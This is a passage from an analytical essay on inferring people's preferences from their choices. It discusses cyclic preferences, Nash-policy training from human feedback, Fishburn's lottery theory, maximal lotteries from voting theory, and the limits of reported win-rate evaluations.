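Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so even an observer with perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour cannot rule out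 any account of what they want.

Three extreme explanations fit the person who chooses between jobs:

- They want nothing, and make these choices out of fixed habit.
- They want to make exactly these choices, and do so perfectly rationally.
- They want to avoid making exactly these choices, and always do the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the three extreme explanations. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour. The extreme explanations contain hardly anything else, while a sensible one must also separate the person's wants from their biases, which makes it longer. The reverse of a sensible explanation, in which the person has the opposite wants and the opposite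 biases, is only a few symbols longer than the original. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation was short.

Being unable to rule out any reward function carries a large practical risk. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever a system in this position does, it may fall short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible course of action would.

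Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's wants or biases that observation alone can't supply. People make such assumptions all the time. They often agree about when someone is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share many of these assumptions. Almost everyone would accept, for instance, that the type size in an advert is no reason to take a job.

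Under that assumption, a system could test the preferences by printing all the salaries in the same size and offering the jobs again. If the person now chose C over A only 35% of the time, the cycle would be gone and the ranking would be A, B, C. Reversing the weakest preference gives the same ranking, but the test adds a reason the person could recognise. If changing the type size instead reduced their preference for A over B to 45%, the ranking would be B, C, A, and reversing the weakest preference would have given the wrong ranking.

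The test would be harder to interpret if the cycle had disappeared after the system put the commuting time in large type. The new display might have helped the person notice something they care about or pushed them towards a different answer. Asking them whether they had overlooked the commute would help, but the experiments on revision showed that the way a system presents a conflict can influence how people resolve it.

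Sometimes there will be no mistake to correct. Fred knows what his lunches cost and how they taste, and the person who expects to feel regret is right about their own feelings, so correcting mistakes would leave both of them with their cycles. A system could still use one of the other rules to impose a ranking, but it could not describe this as correcting an error. If the person wants a ranking for their own reasons, such as planning ahead, they can choose a rule for that purpose. Otherwise, the system has to find a way to act on cyclic preferences.

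## What Nash training gives a person whose preferences are cyclic

A Nash policy lets a system make recommendations from cyclic preferences without removing the cycle. For the person choosing between jobs, the system would recommend each job with some probability, and no other policy would win more than half of the person's comparisons against this one. Whether this mixture can represent what the person would ideally want depends on where its probabilities come from.

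### The mixture for the three jobs

Call the difference between P(x over y) and P(y over x) the margin of x over y. A's margin over B is 0.8, B's margin over C is 0.4 and C's margin over A is 0.2. In a cycle of three, the Nash policy gives each option a probability equal to the margin between the *other* two, divided by the sum of all three margins:

- A gets 0.4/1.4 = 2/7, or about 29%.
- B gets 0.2/1.4 = 1/7, or about 14%.
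- C gets 0.8/1.4 = 4/7, or about 57%.

We can check this by comparing the mixture with a rival that always recommends the same job:

| Rival | Win rate when the mixture gives A | When it gives B | When it gives C | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Always B | 90% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Always C | 40% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

No single job beats the mixture, and no other mixture does either, because its win rate would be an average of these figures.

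The system recommends job C most often, 57% of the time, because the person prefers A to B by such a large margin. That is a strange reason to take C, which comes last when the system reverses the weakest preference.

The mixture can also change in strange ways. Suppose the person comes to like C more, and chooses it over A 70% of the time instead of 60%. C's share then falls from 57% to 50%, while B's rises from 14% to 25%, although the person likes B no better than before. This makes sense in a game, because C has become a stronger move and B is the best reply to it, but the person looking for a job has no opponent.

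Munos and colleagues see it as an advantage of the Nash policy that it changes smoothly when the mix of people changes slightly. That is true near their evenly balanced cycle, but not near a tie between two options. If the person chose C over A 51% of the time, the Nash policy would recommend C about two-thirds of the time. At 49%, A would beat both other jobs and the policy would always recommend A.

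### The scale behind the probabilities

The probabilities also depend on how the modeller measures the strength of a preference. The same person gets three different mixtures:

| Measure of strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only which job wins more often | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Win rate | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| Log-odds | 25% | 12% | 64% |

Each mixture is unbeaten only when judged by its own measure. If we count wins, always recommending B beats the log-odds mixture 53% of the time, and always recommending A beats the equal mixture 60% of the time.

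Win rates are easy to interpret because they predict how often the person would choose one system's recommendation over another's. But like any choice probability, they don't measure how much the choice matters.

### Lotteries for one person

Decision theorists proposed such mixtures for individuals long before anyone trained language models this way. Peter Fishburn (1988) credits Germain Kreweras with proving in 1961 that a most-preferred lottery exists even when preferences are cyclic. Fishburn developed the theory much further. In a later survey, *Nontransitive Preferences*, he writes that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, and calls other theorists' aversion to such preferences unjustified.

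His theory makes assumptions about how people compare lotteries. For a cycle of three options, two are enough:

- **Continuity:** if the person prefers p to q and q to r, some lottery between p and r is exactly as good to them as q.
- **Convexity:** if the person prefers p to both q and r, they also prefer p to any lottery between q and r. The same goes if they prefer both q and r to p, or find each of them as good as p.

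Larger sets of options need a further assumption, called symmetry. Fishburn proves that a strength-of-preference function v then represents the person's preferences between lotteries. Its value v(p, q) is the average of v(x, y), with x drawn from lottery p and y from lottery q. The theory requires neither transitivity nor the independence axiom.

Fishburn also proves that the person's preferences between lotteries determine v up to multiplication by a positive constant. The modeller can therefore get the scale from the person instead of picking one. A system could ask, "What chance of getting A, with C otherwise, would be as good to you as getting B for certain?" An answer of one-third would fit the win rates, 28% would fit the log-odds and 50% would fit equal strengths.

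A second question of this kind would determine the whole mixture, and a third would test the theory. If the win rates are right, the person should also find C as good as a gamble that gives B with a one-third chance and A otherwise. It follows that they should find A as good as a gamble that gives C with an 80% chance and B otherwise. If they gave a very different figure, no function of Fishburn's kind would fit their preferences. Ordinary comparison data don't include answers to such questions, so Nash training has to assume a scale.

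Convexity is also a stronger assumption than it seems. It implies that someone who finds two jobs equally good must find a coin toss between them just as good, but a person who hates suspense may not. Fishburn mentions that Mark Machina cited experimental evidence that people often violate this condition.

Even if the assumptions hold, a lottery can be unbeaten without being better than any other. Fishburn points out that in a cycle of three, the person finds the unbeaten lottery as good as every other lottery over the same options, so it is both a most-preferred and a least-preferred lottery. The person looking for a job therefore has no reason to prefer either the mixture or B to the other.

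### Whether the person would want a lottery

The best argument for the mixture is that it leaves all three preferences as they are, so nobody has to justify overturning one of them.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, add that people with cyclic preferences can still choose consistently if lotteries are available. They consider two conditions:

- If someone chooses an outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.
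- If someone chooses an outcome from each of two sets, they also choose it from the combined set.

Brandl and Brandt prove that choices meet both conditions exactly when they come from continuous and convex preferences, whether or not those preferences are transitive. In reply to the money pump, they argue that it involves only trades of one job for another, and that someone who already holds their favourite mixture would not want to exchange it for anything else.

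This protection ends when the lottery is drawn. If the person gets C, they will prefer B, and an exploiter can begin the usual trades. To stay safe, they would have to turn down a job they prefer, and do so because of an earlier lottery. Gustafsson thinks a rational person cannot make this kind of resolute choice.

A similar problem arises when a choice comes in stages. LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, compare choosing from all the options at once with first choosing a smaller set and then choosing from it. The results can differ radically if preferences are cyclic, but agree if they are transitive. LaValle and Fishburn defend cyclic preferences but accept that this can count in favour of transitivity.

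Suppose, for example, that the person must either accept job C today or wait and choose between jobs A and B tomorrow. They know they would choose A tomorrow, and they prefer C to A, so they accept C. If today's offer were A, they would expect to choose B over C tomorrow, so they would accept A. If it were B, they would expect to choose C over A, so they would accept B. They accept whichever job is offered first, and the 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 do not affect the decision.

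The mixture is more attractive when the person can have some of everything. Brandl and Brandt note that the shares can be shares of time or money instead of probabilities. A freelancer could spend two days in seven on A, one on B and four on C. With Baumann's numbers for Fred's lunches, he would have pizza three days in eight, saltimbocca three days in eight and spaghetti on the other two. He might well enjoy the variety, though we can't tell from his preferences between single lunches.

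Many important choices cannot be divided up like this. Fishburn describes an experiment that Kenneth May published in 1954, in which 62 college students compared three hypothetical marriage partners. One was the most intelligent, another the best looking and the third the richest. Seventeen students had the same cycle, preferring in each pair the partner who was better in two of the three respects. If a student's three preferences were equally strong, the Nash policy would pick each partner a third of the time. Probably few of these students would want to choose a spouse this way, however well informed they were.

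Someone might still decide on reflection that a lottery is the fairest way to treat their own conflicting preferences. They would then want the lottery, and a system that aims at idealised desires should respect this. But the system would have to find out whether a person wants this, because someone can have all three preferences and hate the idea of a lottery. An adviser of the kind Railton describes would take that feeling into account, but a Nash policy trained on comparisons between jobs can't, because those comparisons don't record it.

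### When the cycle is a mistake

A Nash policy also preserves any mistakes in the comparisons. If the person would rank the jobs A, B, C on reflection, but chose C over A because the salary caught their eye, the policy would recommend their worst job 57% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would put A first. It would be right only by luck, but in this case the Nash policy gives worse advice even though it represents the person's choices more faithfully.

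Response times are a limited safeguard against mistaking hesitation or impulse for preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues looked for cycles in people's majority choices and checked whether every choice in a cycle was, on average, faster than that person's median response time. This was true of 54% of the cycles in one experiment and 90% in the other. Such cycles are unlikely to come from hesitation between nearly equal options, but some of the fast choices may still be impulses.

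### The pull of the reference model

The penalty for moving away from the reference model, which most Nash training includes, also changes the mixture. Zhou and colleagues give the condition that the resulting policy π must satisfy, which we can write as:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) × e^(P(y over π)/τ)

As before, μ is the reference model and τ is the size of the penalty. Solving this numerically for the three jobs gives:

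| Reference model (A, B, C) | Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 28.6% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Equal shares | 0.1 | 43.4% | 14.8% | 41.8% |
| Equal shares | 1 | 36.6% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.1 | 52.3% | 28.8% | 18.9% |

C's share falls from 57% to 19% if the reference model mostly recommends B. A gains the most because it does so well against B. These shifts don't reflect a change in the person, whose choice probabilities are the same in every row.

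*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) finds that simple self-play may become unstable if the penalty is too small. The paper's method avoids this by also keeping each new policy close to an earlier one. But it keeps the original penalty, so its target is still the shifted mixture.

### What voting theory can justify

The case for the mixture is stronger when the comparisons come from many people. If each person always makes the same choice in a given pair, P(x over y) is the share of people who prefer x, and the Nash policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Tiapkin and colleagues call it the von Neumann winner.

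Brandl and Brandt describe several attractive properties of this rule:

- If a majority prefers one option to each of the others, the rule always picks that option.
- If two groups separately arrive at the same mixture, they also arrive at it when they merge.
- Adding near-copies of an option does not help or harm the other options.

Their main theorem is that only one way of combining people's preferences over lotteries treats everyone equally and meets Kenneth Arrow's two classic conditions. The group must respect unanimous preferences, and its preferences among some of the options must not depend on how people feel about the rest. Maximal lotteries are the group's most-preferred outcomes under this method.

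In their example, 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals, three of which form a majority cycle. The rule gives weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to the three proposals in the cycle and nothing to the fourth. The delegates can blend the budgets in these proportions rather than draw lots. For example, they would spend 30% on health.

The theorem assumes that each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that this produces cycles among lotteries even for people who rank the basic options consistently. These are the winner cycles that Butler and Pogrebna looked for, and Birnbaum's reanalysis found much less evidence of them than of regret cycles.

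A Nash policy also never gives an option from outside a group if every option in the group beats every option outside it. For example, if A, B and C all beat a fourth job, the policy never recommends the fourth. Suppose a policy did sometimes give an outside option. A rival that gave only the inside options, in the same proportions, would tie on average when the policy gave an inside option and win more than half the time when it gave an outside one. The rival would beat the policy overall, and no rival can beat a Nash policy.

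Common training choices can undermine these properties. With the penalty, the policy gives some probability to every option the reference model might give, including options that lose to all the others. Using log-odds as the payoff can break the property about merging groups. For example, suppose one group has the same choice probabilities as the person in the running example, and an equally large group has log-odds half as big. A policy trained on either group alone gives C 63.7% of the time, but a policy trained on both together gives it only 62.5% of the time.

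Some of these properties are useful for one person too. If a recruiter lists job B three times, the Nash policy still gives the three copies a total probability of 1/7 and keeps the probabilities of A and C the same. The least-squares ranking changes from A, C, B to A, B, C, because C now loses to three jobs instead of one.

But the main reason for treating voters equally is that each has a claim to be heard, which a person's passing moods do not. Someone may want the choices they make when rested to count for more than those they make when tired, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

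### What the win rates measure

Researchers report that Nash methods do well in tests, but these results provide little evidence about cycles. Huang and colleagues, whose model combines a ranking with a cyclic part, report a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard. In both tests, a language model compares a system's answers with those of a fixed competitor. Huang and colleagues also report that their method significantly outperforms SPPO, the self-play method described earlier, whether SPPO uses an ordinary reward model or a general preference model.

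In that comparison, Huang and colleagues introduce a new preference model and a new training method at the same time. SPPO is also a Nash method, so the comparison does not test Nash training against ordinary reward maximisation.

Munos and colleagues trained several models to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset and compared them with a model trained with a reward model, using Google's PaLM 2 to judge which summaries were better. They wanted to capture the preferences of a randomly chosen human, so even a clear win would show that the method serves a population well, but not that it suits any one person.

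Other tests have similar limits. Zhou and colleagues trained EGPO and its competitors for the same number of passes through the data and compared them using the "ground truth" preferences that defined the task. This is a good way to find which algorithm plays the game best, but it doesn't test whether the game is the right one. Tiapkin and colleagues describe their language-model results as competitive.

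Hu and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, on human choices from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. They report consistent improvements over earlier preference-based methods. However, their method learns from images that the model generates during training, while the standard alternative, Diffusion-DPO, was designed to learn from a fixed collection. Training on newly generated images could explain the improvements even if nobody's preferences were cyclic.

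There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that cycles explain these gains. In the running example, a system that maximises the reward model's score always recommends A. The Nash policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with that system, as it does against any system that recommends only these three jobs. A higher win rate would need another cause, such as the other system sometimes giving answers outside the cycle.

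A fairer test would train two systems with the same data and algorithm, remove the cyclic part from one system's preference model, and compare their answers to prompts where people's preferences are known to be cyclic. For individuals, win rates are the wrong measure, because the mixture can only tie with the options in a cycle of three. Researchers could instead find people who repeat the same cycle, let them choose between a random draw from the mixture and a single recommendation, and ask them after the draw whether they are glad of their choice.
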